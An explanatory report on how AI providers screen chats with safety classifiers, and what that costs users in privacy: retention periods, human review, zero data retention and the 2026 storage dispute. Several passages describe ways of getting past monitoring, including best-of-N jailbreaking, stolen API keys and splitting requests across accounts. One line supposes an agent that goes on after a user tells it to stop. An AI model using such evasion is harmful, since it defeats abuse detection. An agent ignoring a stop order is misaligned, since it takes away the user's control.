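# Safety screening of AI conversations and its cost to privacy

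## What happens to a conversation when it is screened for safety?

Safety screening automatically checks what people write to an AI system, and what the system writes back, for signs of danger or unlawful use. Companies that offer chatbots and other AI products do this with safety classifiers, which are programs, usually small AI models, that score text or images for categories such as self-harm, weapons or fraud. A high enough score produces a flag, and the company may then block the message, store it, or have an employee or contractor read it. People tell chatbots about their health, their marriages and their legal troubles, so screening reduces their privacy even when it works as intended. How much privacy they lose depends mainly on which company runs the classifier and what that company does with the text afterwards, which users seldom see.

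A hypothetical counselling app handles one million messages a day. People write to it about grief, drinking and panic attacks, and an AI model replies. The small firm behind the app has not built its own classifier, so it sends every message to a moderation service run by another company. Such a service is usually called a third-party classifier.

### The path of one message

A user of the app writes that she has not slept since the funeral and no longer sees the point. Her message travels to the app's server encrypted, and the server decrypts it because neither a classifier nor an answering model can ordinarily process encrypted text. The server then sends one copy to the moderation service and another to the answering model.

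Some apps wait for the scores before they ask for an answer, and others ask for both together. Developers who build on OpenAI's models can do either, according to OpenAI's technical guide *Moderation*. To get both together, the developer adds one setting to the request, and the answer comes back with two sets of scores, one for the user's words and one for the model's. The model generates its reply whatever the scores are, so the app has to check them before it shows anything. If an app displays the reply word by word as the model produces it, the scores arrive only once the reply is complete, when the user may have already read most of it. A moderation step can also fail and return an error instead of scores, and the app must then decide whether to show the unscreened reply.

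The company decides what happens after a conversation is flagged. It can withhold the reply, show a helpline number before it, or hand the conversation to a different model. According to OpenAI's *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025), ChatGPT uses a router to move the parts of a conversation that show acute distress to models that the company has prepared to handle them with advice from mental-health experts.

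According to OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026), automated systems first pick out content that may break the rules, and staff may then review it. The user may then receive a warning, face a restriction or lose the account, and can appeal. If the system and trained reviewers detect possible signs of serious self-harm in a teenager whose account is linked to a parent's, OpenAI may also alert the parents. It commits to sharing only what the parents or the emergency services need.

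### How a classifier scores and flags

OpenAI's moderation model makes a good specimen, because the company publishes what goes in and what comes out. Text or an image goes in; the model does not handle audio. Out comes a score between 0 and 1 for each of 13 categories, a yes or no for each, and one overall yes or no. The worked example in the guide is a single frame from a war film. Four of its 13 results were these:

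| Category | Score | Flag |
|---|---|---|
| violence | 0.860 | yes |
| violence/graphic | 0.377 | no |
| harassment/threatening | 0.002 | no |
| self-harm | 0.001 | no |

The overall result was a flag because one category was flagged. A category is flagged when its score reaches a threshold, so the threshold for violence must be at most 0.86 and the one for graphic violence must be above 0.377. Developers also receive the raw scores, so they can set their own thresholds. Suppose the grieving user's message scores 0.62 for self-harm/intent, the category for people who write that they are harming themselves or intend to. A threshold of 0.5 would flag her message, but one of 0.8 would not. The lower threshold catches more people in real danger, but it also flags more people who are grieving and safe.

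A score measures the model's confidence that the content falls in a category, not whether it is dangerous or the user is guilty. The frame from the war film, for example, depicts violence, but there is nothing wrong with it. OpenAI warns developers that even a refusal can be flagged if it discusses the harmful thing it refuses, and advises them to use scores as signals for their own policy rather than as automatic grounds for blocking. The company also plans to keep upgrading the model, so developers may need to reset their thresholds for new versions.

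Accuracy varies considerably between categories. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) reports the area under the precision-recall curve for each category, which measures how well a classifier finds true cases without flagging false ones across different thresholds. A perfect classifier would score 1. In text tests from September 2024, the model scored 0.950 for sexual content, 0.826 for self-harm intent, 0.673 for self-harm instructions and 0.637 for threatening harassment. These scores depend partly on how common each category is in the test set, so they can't be read as error rates for a counselling app.

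Other classifiers take in different amounts of a conversation. The moderation company Hive built its *CSE Text Classifier API* with Thorn, an American child-protection non-profit. The API accepts at most 1,024 characters at a time, or fewer than 200 words, and returns scores for seven labels, including sextortion. Thorn also sells a product whose language models process complete conversations line by line. The longer input probably gives better results, because whether a sentence is a threat or a joke often depends on context, but it also exposes more of the conversation to whoever runs the classifier.

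A company can screen images without scoring them. It computes a hash, a short digital fingerprint, from each image that a user uploads and compares it with the hashes of known illegal images. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity, supplies a list of more than 3.2 million such hashes for child sexual abuse material (CSAM), along with lists of web addresses and of the code words that offenders use (IWF, *Our Dynamic Lists*). A match is strong evidence, but this method finds only images that an analyst has already classified, so a company needs a classifier to detect new material.

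### Where the screening runs, and who receives the text

When screening runs on the user's own phone or computer, the text does not have to be sent anywhere to be checked. Screening can also run on the servers that produce the answer, or on a separate system at the same company, as when some providers check stored messages later. Neither adds a new recipient, because the company already has the message. Screening by an outside company usually does add one, unless that company already receives the messages for another purpose. If the counselling app buys both its answers and its moderation scores from OpenAI, OpenAI would receive the messages even without screening. If the app runs its own answering model and uses OpenAI only for moderation, screening is the only reason the messages leave the app.

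An outside party is harder to spot when an app reaches a model through a cloud reseller than when it calls a moderation service directly. Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), sells access to other companies' models through its Bedrock service. InfoQ (2026) reported that until June 2026 the makers of those models never saw the traffic. Then Anthropic released its model Claude Fable 5. AWS explained at the launch that customers who wanted to use it on Bedrock had to turn on a setting that let Bedrock store their data and share it with Anthropic. Anthropic also required human review.

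By the autumn AWS had dropped the sharing. According to AWS's *Data retention*, the old setting no longer sends anything to a model maker. Prompts and outputs are still stored, but AWS keeps them itself, for up to 30 days. AWS also carries out the human review that Anthropic still requires as a condition of access. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, it reviews only traffic that a classifier has flagged. For firms that use Claude through Amazon, which company stores their conversations depends on the product they use. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, AWS holds the retained data for Bedrock, while Anthropic holds them for the similarly named Claude Platform on AWS.

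Specialist vendors are another kind of outside party, and OpenAI uses two of them against child abuse. It is a member of the IWF, as the IWF confirms, and uses the charity's blocklists. It gets a library of hashes and a classifier from Thorn. According to OpenAI's *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* (2025), hash matching finds known images among the uploads, Thorn's classifier looks for new ones, and the company's own experts examine material only after a classifier has flagged it. OpenAI reports what they confirm to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the American clearing house for such reports, and bans the account. If the person came through another company's app, OpenAI notifies that app's developer, who can then ban the user too.

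Neither service requires Thorn or the IWF to see what people upload to ChatGPT. The IWF's members load its lists into their own systems and do the matching there. Thorn's customers run certain parts of its software on their own machines, and Thorn advertises that they share only "limited data" with it. A vendor's name in a provider's safety policy is therefore little evidence that the vendor receives any content.

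A provider can also hire a contractor to read flagged conversations. Staff at another firm then see those conversations, even if the provider runs every classifier itself.

### Four costs

Complaints about screening tend to combine disclosure of the text to another company, storage, reading by a person, and later use for some other purpose. In practice, these often occur separately, and a remedy for one may not affect the others. The changes at AWS, for example, ended only the disclosure to Anthropic.

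An app that sends text to OpenAI's moderation endpoint (an endpoint is an address to which software sends one kind of request) discloses that text to OpenAI, but the company's table of data controls lists no abuse-monitoring log for that endpoint, no other stored data and no use for training. By default, OpenAI logs traffic to the endpoints that generate answers for up to 30 days. An app can use the same classifier either way. By OpenAI's account, a request for scores alone leaves no log, but a request for scores together with an answer is logged unless the customer has arranged otherwise.

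Some customers have zero data retention, a contract setting that bars the provider from keeping prompts and responses. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) states that automated systems still evaluate every interaction as it happens, and that the company keeps only images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material, for manual review. So a provider can screen text without storing it, and large ones already do. Customers largely have to trust that the data is deleted, though, because they cannot see inside the provider's servers.

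For the counselling app, the four kinds of privacy loss differ by orders of magnitude. The app sends the service a million messages a day, or 365 million a year, because the service must receive every message to score it, dangerous or not. The service may store none of them, or it may keep each for 30 days and so hold 30 million at any time. If the classifier flags one message in a thousand and people read every flagged message, they read a thousand a day. The app can disclose less by leaving out names, and the sample requests in OpenAI's guide contain only the classifier's name and the content. This helps less than it might, since people who write to a counsellor tend to mention their husbands, employers and doctors.

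The app may also keep its own records. OpenAI suggests that developers use the scores for logging, audit trails and human-review queues. Even a log of scores alone can be sensitive, because a series of high self-harm/intent scores beside an account number amounts to a record of the user's mental health. Deleting all the user's messages would leave that record in place.

Later use is the hardest of the four to predict. Text that a company kept for safety may later be used to train a model or meet a court's demand. OpenAI, for example, trained its moderation model partly on de-identified real-world data. The company does not train on what customers send through its programming interface unless they opt in, so the counselling app's messages should stay out of the training data. The real-world text presumably came from customers who had opted in or from other products, and few of the people who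 wrote it can have expected it to train a classifier.

### Why agents widen what gets screened

A chatbot's classifier works mostly on words that the user chose to type. An agent, an AI system that carries out tasks with other software, brings in much more data. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes the company's personal agents, called dots, which each have their own computer and work across whatever apps the user connects. Their tasks include scheduling meetings and making travel arrangements, according to CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*. To book a trip, an agent may have to open an inbox, a calendar and a folder of old tickets.

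Providers have their own reason to screen that material. OpenAI points out that a risk can develop in the middle of an agent's task, for example when the agent carries on after the user has told it to stop. A check on the user's opening request would miss this. When a developer switches on OpenAI's moderation for an agent, it covers the instructions the agent sends to other software and the responses it receives, as long as these appear in the conversation. A response may contain an email from the user's sister, who has never used the app or agreed to be screened.

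## What do AI providers keep, for how long, and who can read it?

Providers generally keep flagged conversations longer than ordinary ones, and someone is more likely to read them. How much longer they are kept depends on the company and on whether the user is a consumer or a business customer.

Most of the periods in the table come from the providers' own documents: Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* for consumers and *How long do you store my organization's data?* for businesses, Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026), and similar guides from OpenAI and Microsoft. *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* (Christakis, 2026) covers ChatGPT as of February 2026. An API is a programming interface that lets other companies' apps use a provider's models.

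| Service | Ordinary conversation | Flagged or human-reviewed conversation |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | While it stays in the user's history; temporary chats about 30 days | No separate period disclosed |
| Claude, consumer plans | Up to 30 days after the user deletes it; up to 5 years, de-identified, if the user allows training | If flagged: text up to 2 years, scores up to 7 |
| Gemini | 18 months by default; 72 hours with activity off | If reviewed: up to 3 years |
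| Copilot, consumer version | 18 months, unless the user deletes it sooner | No separate period in Microsoft's answers on human review |
| OpenAI's API | Up to 30 days in the abuse-monitoring log | Longer if the law requires it or to prevent harm |
| Anthropic's API | Up to 30 days | If flagged: text up to 2 years, scores up to 7 |

### Consumer chatbots

When a Claude user deletes a chat, it disappears from the user's history immediately, and Anthropic erases it from its own systems within 30 days. If a classifier flags a chat, Anthropic may keep the text for up to two years and the classifier's scores for up to seven. The rule refers to the inputs and outputs of a flagged chat, so one alarming sentence may cause the whole conversation to be kept. Christakis explains that old scores help a company see whether a classifier has started to flag more or less often. Monthly totals would seem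 to show this about as well, though they wouldn't help identify repeat offenders.

Gemini users can have their chats deleted automatically after 3, 18 or 36 months, or turn automatic deletion off. Deletion does not remove chats that a human reviewer has read. Google keeps those for up to three years, along with related details such as the user's language, device type and location. A user can shorten the ordinary period to 72 hours by turning off a setting called Keep activity or by starting a temporary chat. Either choice also stops people from reading her chats to improve the product. However, if she turns off the setting and then submits feedback, it can include her chats from the last 24 hours, which people may then read. With either choice, reviewers can still read chats to protect Google, its users or the public.

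Some of these reviewers work for outside contractors. Google disconnects a chat from the user's account before sending it to reviewers, but people often identify themselves in what they write. *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, by King, Klyman and colleagues, cites interviews by the reporters Goel and Webb with contract workers who reviewed chats for Meta. The workers routinely had access to identifying information, and the reporters identified at least one person from the chats they were shown.

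Users of Microsoft's consumer Copilot cannot opt out of human review, which Microsoft says is because it has to keep the service safe. People read some conversations to improve the product and others because they may break the rules. Microsoft also works with outside research organisations, which can review conversation logs to learn, for example, how people search for extremist content. Its answer on the subject does not name these organisations.

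### What business customers can change

Business customers start with shorter retention periods and can negotiate. OpenAI's abuse-monitoring log may contain prompts, responses and classifier results, but customers can apply to have their content left out under one of two settings, Modified Abuse Monitoring or Zero Data Retention (ZDR). OpenAI must approve the customer for either setting. A customer that wants its data stored in Europe, Britain or most other regions outside the United States generally needs this approval first. An approved customer becomes responsible for making sure its users follow OpenAI's policies, and for any moderation and reporting the law requires of it.

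The two settings treat the abuse-monitoring log the same way, but they differ over what OpenAI calls application state, the data it stores so that a feature can work. By default, one of its main endpoints stores each response for at least 30 days so an app can pick up a conversation where it stopped. Modified Abuse Monitoring leaves that storage available, while ZDR switches it off. Even with ZDR, OpenAI keeps uploaded files and saved conversation records until the customer deletes them. If the counselling app let people upload letters from their doctors through the file service, those letters could stay on OpenAI's servers for years.

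Anthropic's ordinary zero data retention (ZDR) works much the same way. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, it excludes the file service, the chat interfaces sold to teams and companies and, with few exceptions, Anthropic's strongest models, which require 30 days of storage. Anthropic also keeps its safety classifiers' results under ZDR agreements.

It is harder to tell how long Anthropic keeps messages from customers without ZDR. One of its documents says the company deletes API inputs and outputs within 30 days. Another says the company does not retain conversation content by default, except for its strongest models. Both can be true, because 30 days is only an upper limit, but a customer can't tell from them how long Anthropic keeps an ordinary prompt.

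Microsoft sells OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud. In September 2024, Microsoft's privacy page mentioned storing prompts for up to 30 days, but by February 2025 it no longer did. A customer noticed the change and asked on Microsoft's public forum whether the rule still applied (Simon, 2025, *Azure OpenAI Data Retention Privacy 2025*). A Microsoft employee, Singh, replied that it did and that OpenAI had no access to the data. According to Microsoft Tech Community, if Azure's system suspects a violation, it may set aside a sample of the customer's prompts and responses for a Microsoft reviewer.

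Some larger Azure customers can apply to end this human review, though Microsoft warns that it may then detect abuse less accurately. Microsoft has nevertheless ended human review for all customers of the version of Copilot that it sells to businesses as part of Microsoft 365. It monitors that version for abuse in real time and gives neither people nor automated systems standing access to customers' data.

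If an accountant asks the business version of Copilot about a client's debts and the consumer version about her own, Microsoft's reviewers may read the second conversation but not the first. One argument for the difference is that a business customer has signed a contract and has administrators who can deal with an employee's misuse, while a consumer may be anonymous. But human review is not essential to running a chatbot, since Microsoft does without it for customers with more bargaining power, though this may reduce accuracy.

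Training follows the same pattern. King and colleagues found that providers typically leave business customers' data out of training unless the customer opts in, but use consumers' data unless the consumer opts out, where that option exists. They describe this as a two-tiered system.

Business terms protect the organisation that signs them, but may protect the person typing less. If an employee uses Gemini through a work account, the employer's administrator controls the settings, and Google says the employee may not be able to see how long her chats are kept. Anthropic makes transcripts of some sessions on employees' own machines available through its Compliance API, and keeps them for six years unless the employer has set a different period. Similarly, the counselling app's contract with the provider governs its users' messages, though the users had no part in negotiating it.

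### The exceptions to zero data retention

Even the strictest of these ordinary contracts has three exceptions. One is for images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material (CSAM), which OpenAI keeps for manual review even under zero data retention (ZDR). American law requires providers to report such material when they learn of it, so it would be hard for them to promise to delete flagged images without reviewing them.

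A second exception is the legal hold, in which a lawsuit or court order requires a company to keep records it would normally delete. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all reserve the right to keep data longer on legal grounds, and Anthropic also reserves the right to keep data from its consumer products longer to resolve disputes. A provider's contract with a customer can't exempt it from a legal hold. ZDR still helps, because the provider can't hand over text it has already deleted.

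Safety investigations are the third, and here OpenAI and Anthropic differ. Under an arrangement called Safety Retention, OpenAI can make particular models ineligible for ZDR or Modified Abuse Monitoring for a particular customer if it reasonably needs to investigate or prevent "severe risk activity". It must first notify the customer in writing. It may then store anything the customer sends to those models that OpenAI's classifiers flag as a possible violation, and people may read it. The customer's other traffic stays under the old terms. OpenAI notifies only the customer, so the counselling app's users would not hear about the change unless the app told them.

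Anthropic's exception is broader. If its systems flag a chat, Anthropic may keep the inputs and outputs for up to two years without advance notice, even if the customer has ZDR or its special arrangement for American health data. Suppose the counselling app used Claude under ordinary ZDR and handled a million messages a day, and the classifier flagged one in a thousand. After two years, Anthropic could hold 730,000 flagged messages, which would include many of the most painful things people had written to the app.

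OpenAI's Private Safety Processing and Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards are newer arrangements meant to continue safety monitoring while limiting what the companies' staff can see.

### Flagged chats as training data

Anthropic may train on a consumer's flagged chats even if she has opted out of training. Its *Is my data used for model training?* lists a safety flag as a reason for using a conversation, separate from the user's permission. The company may analyse flagged chats to improve how it detects violations and enforces its rules, and it may train models on them for its Safeguards team. *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (Wheeler, 2025) noted this exception in August 2025, when Anthropic announced that it would train on consumers' chats unless they objected.

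Google's notice is less clear about whether chats can be used to update safety classifiers when Keep activity is off. Google gives "updating safety classifiers and model filters" as an example of how it uses chats to protect people from harm, and turning the setting off does not stop protective uses. But it also promises not to use future chats to improve its AI models if the setting is off and the user submits no feedback. Safety classifiers are usually AI models too, so either statement could apply to them.

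Providers have a good reason to train on flagged chats. People in distress rarely write the way researchers imagine, and conversations flagged by mistake are especially useful for training the classifier to avoid similar mistakes. A classifier that returns only scores is also much less likely than a chatbot to repeat someone's words to a stranger. Still, the grieving user may have turned training off because of what she was writing about, and she will probably never learn that the setting did not apply.

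### What outside researchers found

Theodore Christakis, a law professor in Grenoble, compared five consumer chatbots: ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek. Between 1 and 23 February 2026 he collected their policies, terms and help pages, and the warnings and settings shown to users on screen. He left out business and API use, children, voice conversations and chatbots embedded in other software, such as Copilot.

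All five companies promise in some form not to sell users' data, and Christakis considers the promises genuine. But the companies also share data with vendors, sometimes for safety audits, and he found that they typically disclose too little for users to work out who may have access to their conversations or what safeguards apply. He recommends that providers state which vendors and teams can see readable chats and which receive only redacted or derived data. He studied what the companies publish and did not audit their systems, so he can't show how much sharing takes place.

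Christakis also found that all five companies reserve the right to have people read conversations. Only Google told users plainly not to type anything they would not want a reviewer to see. The companies rarely specify when a chat will be selected for human review, and users generally cannot find out whether theirs has been. Christakis suggests telling them where feasible. For subjects such as health, he proposes a "Sealed Mode" with no training or advertising, strict limits on storage, as little human review as possible and encryption that restricts what insiders can see. But in a 2024 Consumer Reports survey that he cites, 45% of more than 2,000 American adults thought chatbot companies should never store health information.

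*User Privacy and Large Language Models*, an earlier Stanford study, covered more companies. King and colleagues examined 28 documents from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, mostly as they stood in May 2025. They needed six documents to cover OpenAI alone. They listed practices to look for, based mainly on California's privacy law, and searched the documents by hand, with a second researcher checking each one's work. All six companies appeared to train on consumers' chats by default, although the evidence for Amazon was a notice in its chatbot, because Amazon's written policies did not address the question.

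The paper is less consistent about storage. Its text says all six companies appear to keep some chat data indefinitely, mainly for safety investigations or quality checks, but its summary table lists only Amazon, Meta and OpenAI as doing so. The discrepancy may come from mixing a company's ordinary retention period for most chats with an open-ended exception for a few. Anthropic's current consumer rules include both. After setting limits of two and seven years for flagged chats, Anthropic adds that "in all cases" it may retain chats as necessary to combat violations of its policy, with no end date.

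## Why keep conversations instead of checking each one and deleting it?

Under zero data retention (ZDR), a provider checks each message separately and then deletes it. OpenAI and Anthropic both argue that this misses some of the most serious misuse, because an attacker can divide the work into requests that each look harmless. To catch that attacker, a provider has to compare many requests or accounts (cross-session detection), so it must keep some record of earlier requests. A running score for each account would be enough to catch some of these attackers, and it reveals much less than the text of their conversations.

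### The argument for memory

Aleah Houze, who heads product policy at OpenAI, gave an example in a briefing covered by Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*. Someone asks about a weakness in a company's software, then in a later conversation asks about remote access or what security tools can detect. The company's own security staff might ask either question, but asking both may be a sign that someone is preparing a break-in. Anthropic makes the same argument about state espionage and data extortion, which it expects to notice only when its classifiers can compare many requests.

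Customers with ZDR are mostly businesses that the provider has approved, but a thief who steals a bank's API key, the code that identifies the bank's software to the provider, can send requests in the bank's name. According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, some of the misuse the company has seen involved stolen credentials, which are hard to detect without watching for abnormal behaviour. The thief may ask Claude to examine a computer network, just as the bank's engineers do. To tell the thief's requests from the engineers', the provider has to know what the bank normally sends.

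Anthropic also cites best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt in the hope that one gets past the safeguards. If each variation independently has a 1% chance of getting through, an attacker who sends 300 has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. But the safeguards would also block about 297 of them, so a count of blocked requests would expose the attacker without the provider having to keep any of the text.

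### How weak evidence adds up

Suppose that one account in 100,000 belongs to a misuser, and that a misuser is three times as likely as anyone else to send a certain kind of request. The odds that a given account belongs to a misuser start at 1 to 99,999, and each such request the provider sees triples them.

| Suspicious requests seen | Odds of a misuser | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 to 99,999 | 0.003% |
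| 5 | 243 to 99,999 | 0.24% |
| 10 | 59,049 to 99,999 | 37% |
| 12 | 531,441 to 99,999 | 84% |

A system that deletes each request after checking it can only judge from one request, as in the top row of the table. If it flagged every request of this sort, about 33,000 flags would be wrong for each one that was right. A system that keeps twelve such requests from one account has a good reason to look more closely, although about one in six accounts with that record would still be innocent. Vetting customers makes little difference to the number of requests needed. If misusers were a tenth as common among approved businesses, the provider would need only about two more requests to be equally confident.

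The calculation assumes that each request is independent evidence, which is often false. Companies hire security testers to attack their systems, and a tester who sends one suspicious request will probably send fifty. Suppose that 100 of the 100,000 accounts belong to testers whose requests look exactly like an attacker's. Then the probability that a suspicious account belongs to the attacker cannot exceed about 1%, however many requests the provider counts. The provider would need another way to tell the attacker from the testers, such as checking who the customer is or reading what the requests are for.

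### What has to be stored

A provider needs to store only one number per account to calculate the sum in the table. It can update the number after each request and delete the text. Anthropic already keeps its classifiers' results under ordinary ZDR agreements, so it could presumably do much of this without storing conversations.

Keeping one score per account would not work well for the hypothetical counselling app, because all its users reach the provider through the app's own account and the score would combine their requests. To separate them, the app would have to attach a code to each user's messages. The code need not reveal the user's name, but it would let the provider build up a record of one person.

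An attacker can also defeat a running score by splitting requests among several accounts. Twelve suspicious requests from one account produce a probability of 84%, but three from each of four accounts leave every account at about 0.03%. The provider has to work out that the four accounts belong to the same attacker, and stored text can help because the accounts may name the same target or reuse the same code.

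Providers can also link accounts using data other than text. According to TryHackMe, a cybersecurity training company, Anthropic detected campaigns to harvest Claude's answers through large numbers of accounts mainly from traffic patterns, such as synchronised timing, rather than the content of individual prompts. Another signal was the same prompt arriving tens of thousands of times across hundreds of accounts. A provider could spot exact copies by storing a hash of each prompt, but an ordinary hash changes completely if the attacker changes one word. To match reworded prompts, the provider would have to keep the text or a numerical summary of its meaning, and that summary might also reveal what the user was discussing.

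Stored text is more clearly necessary when a classifier has failed. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic ran the platforms on which outside contractors rate its models without the classifiers that block dangerous biology. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a reading of the company's report on the security blog ai.rud.is, this affected about 50,000 people and 133 million exchanges. The setting that turned off the classifiers also turned off the record of their flags, so Anthropic had no scores to consult and ran a new classifier over the transcripts it had kept. Excluding deliberate tests, the classifier flagged 62 transcripts, and Anthropic found no evidence of concerning misuse in them. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported that the company nevertheless raised its estimate of the risk its models had posed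 in February from very low to low.

Anthropic could not have carried out this review with scores alone. But the transcripts came from contractors, not customers, and under a 30-day limit Anthropic could have checked only about one of the eleven months. The incident is therefore a good argument for keeping text, but a weaker one for keeping customers' text for 30 days.

Keeping the text also helps to clear people whom a classifier has flagged by mistake. A reviewer who reads the security tester's conversation may find the agreement that authorises the test, which a classifier's score would not show. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* (2026), an analysis by a business research firm, lists reducing false positives among Anthropic's stated reasons for storing data. The provider need not keep the text for this purpose if the customer still has it and can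 investigate the flag, although a dishonest customer would presumably clear itself.

A provider could also wait until an account looks suspicious before it stores any text. In the example above, the probability passes 2% at the seventh request. If the provider began storing text then, it would lose the earlier requests, but it would store nothing from the great majority of accounts. OpenAI's Safety Retention arrangement is somewhat similar, but OpenAI has to notify the customer first, which would warn a customer misusing the model.

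### The dispute of 2026

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to approved partners. It designated both as covered models, which Anthropic's *Covered Models* defines as models whose capabilities substantially exceed those of earlier models and raise the risk from misuse. Anthropic required all prompts and outputs for these models to be stored for 30 days, including on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds.

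The rule changed nothing for consumers, whose chats Anthropic already stored. It affected organisations with ZDR, which had to turn storage on before they could use the new models. Anthropic states that, by default, none of its staff can read the stored text. A small group of approved reviewers can open it in some circumstances, such as when an automated system flags it. A log that the reviewers cannot alter records each access.

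Forrester warned that the rule overrode existing ZDR agreements for traffic to these models and that customers could not opt out. They could keep ZDR only by staying with older models. Reuters, citing The Verge, reported on 10 June that Microsoft was limiting its employees' use of Fable 5 over concerns about customer data and confidential information while its lawyers evaluated the new requirements. Microsoft was meanwhile offering the same model to its cloud customers.

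Other organisations objected for different reasons. The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests AI models on secret questions, declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because it did not want to expose the questions, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*. CX Today's *Fable 5's Double Exposure* noted that Anthropic might hold flagged content for two years, which could conflict with a company's duty of confidentiality to its clients. Willing (2026) reported in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* that banks, healthcare providers and law firms had been unable to adopt the models. Anthropic said, more mildly, that many customers, especially in regulated industries, had found it difficult to use models that required storage.

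Anthropic defended the rule in a passage of its August risk report that Axios quoted. It considered storage essential for detecting sophisticated attacks spread over several requests, even though it expected the rule to be "unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention" and to threaten its business if competitors did not adopt it too.

OpenAI instead committed on 19 August to keep offering zero data retention for its most capable models, although it agreed that some serious risks become visible only across several interactions. It also previewed Private Safety Processing, a system designed to look for such patterns without letting OpenAI staff read the text. Channel Insider's *OpenAI Challenges Anthropic's Data Retention Approach With a Privacy-Focused Alternative* (2026) quoted Zach Powers, security chief of the healthcare AI company Abridge, who praised how well OpenAI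 listened. His praise is little evidence that the system detects attacks, and he had also worked with OpenAI on its practices.

Bloomberg reported the next day that Anthropic would soften its rule. Anthropic confirmed this on 1 September, when it released Fable 5.1. It promised businesses protections equivalent to ZDR, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). Its new system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, would let customers keep the stored data in their own cloud accounts while automated monitoring continued. Until the system was ready, eligible customers could use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with ZDR. This exemption was temporary, and conversations would still be stored under the new system, despite Willing's headline that Anthropic was dropping the requirement.

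By late November, the default was still 30 days. Anthropic had added Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 to the covered models on 9 November. Eligible organisations could temporarily use the three Fable models with ZDR in internal business applications, though Anthropic reserved the right to withdraw the offer. HKU SPACE's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 on AWS*, a repost of an Amazon announcement from the Fable 5.1 launch, gives the offer's end date as 31 December 2026 for customers who use the models through Amazon. A bank whose analysts use Claude might qualify. The counselling app probably would not, because it serves the public, although Anthropic has agreed to let certain products extend ZDR to their own business customers.

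Anthropic waived the rule for some customers less than three weeks after it had called storage essential. It may have decided that a few months without stored text from these customers was an acceptable risk, or that losing their business would cost too much. In either case, it could still accept the case for cross-session detection, as OpenAI does. The two companies' plans now look rather similar. In both, automated systems examine stored conversations, and the customer controls either the storage or the encryption keys.

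### What has stored data caught?

The best evidence for the June rule would be attacks that a provider detected from stored conversations and would have missed by checking each request separately. Anthropic's August report comes closest. According to ai.rud.is, the company had seen attackers use customers' compromised accounts or keys against those same customers, and had caught several of these attacks only by looking across many requests over time. This directly supports the argument about stolen credentials. But "several" is imprecise, and the company may have caught the attacks by adding up scores or noticing unusual traffic rather than by comparing stored text.

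Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In one, criminals stole API keys for AI services and used one of them for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain. By contrast, one breach of a software company took only hours from first access to bulk theft of data. Stored conversations might help investigators understand such a fast attack and protect the next victim, but they would prevent it only if the provider analysed them almost immediately.

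A long campaign can include requests that look suspicious on their own. A group whose methods and targets Anthropic considers consistent with Russian state espionage used AI to rebuild its malware whenever security products detected it. A request for help with this should look suspicious by itself, at least if the attacker states the purpose openly. A better classifier for single requests might catch some of these campaigns without any stored conversations.

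All but one of the cases involved Claude's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, which the June rule does not cover. The exception was illicit distillation, in which someone trains another model on Claude's answers. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos, and notes that Mythos has safeguards that greatly reduce its ability to carry out harmful cyber tasks. The published cases therefore provide little evidence about whether the rule works. The rule had also been in force for less than three months when the period ended, and it may have deterred some attackers.

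Anthropic has also analysed 832 accounts that it banned for cyber-related misuse from March 2025 onwards. That is enough misuse to matter, but the total doesn't separate bans for a single flagrant request from bans for a pattern over a month. OpenAI has offered less evidence, because Houze's example was hypothetical and the company's August announcement contains no real case or count.

Neither company appears to have published figures for how many attacks it caught only because it had stored conversations. Anthropic could probably estimate this without collecting anything new, because it already stores text from most business customers for up to 30 days. It could count the confirmed attacks that its single-request classifiers missed, then test how many of those it could have found from scores and traffic patterns alone. It could also report how far back its investigators had to look, which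 would show whether they need 30 days of text or whether a week would be enough.

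## How many harmless conversations are flagged, and does monitoring change what people say?

Most messages that a safety classifier flags are probably harmless, even when the classifier is accurate, because dangerous messages are rare. It is less clear whether monitoring makes people write less freely. Many say they worry about the privacy of their chats, but there is little evidence about what they leave out.

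### Why most flags are wrong

Suppose that 100 of the counselling app's million daily messages come from people in real danger. The classifier catches 90 of them, but it also wrongly flags 0.5% of the other 999,900 messages, or about 5,000. Fewer than 2% of the day's flags are therefore correct. False flags far outnumber true ones, despite the low error rate, because there are about 10,000 harmless messages for every one from a person in danger.

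A classifier with a tenth of the false-positive rate does much better, though most of its flags are still wrong:

| False-positive rate | True flags a day | False flags a day | Share of flags that are right | Flags stored after 30 days | Flags stored after two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 90 | 5,000 | 1.8% | 153,000 | 3.7 million |
| 0.05% | 90 | 500 | 15% | 17,700 | 431,000 |

The last column assumes that the provider keeps every flagged message for two years, as Anthropic may. At the higher rate, only about 66,000 of the 3.7 million stored messages would come from people in danger. If the provider also kept the conversation around each message, it would hold far more harmless text.

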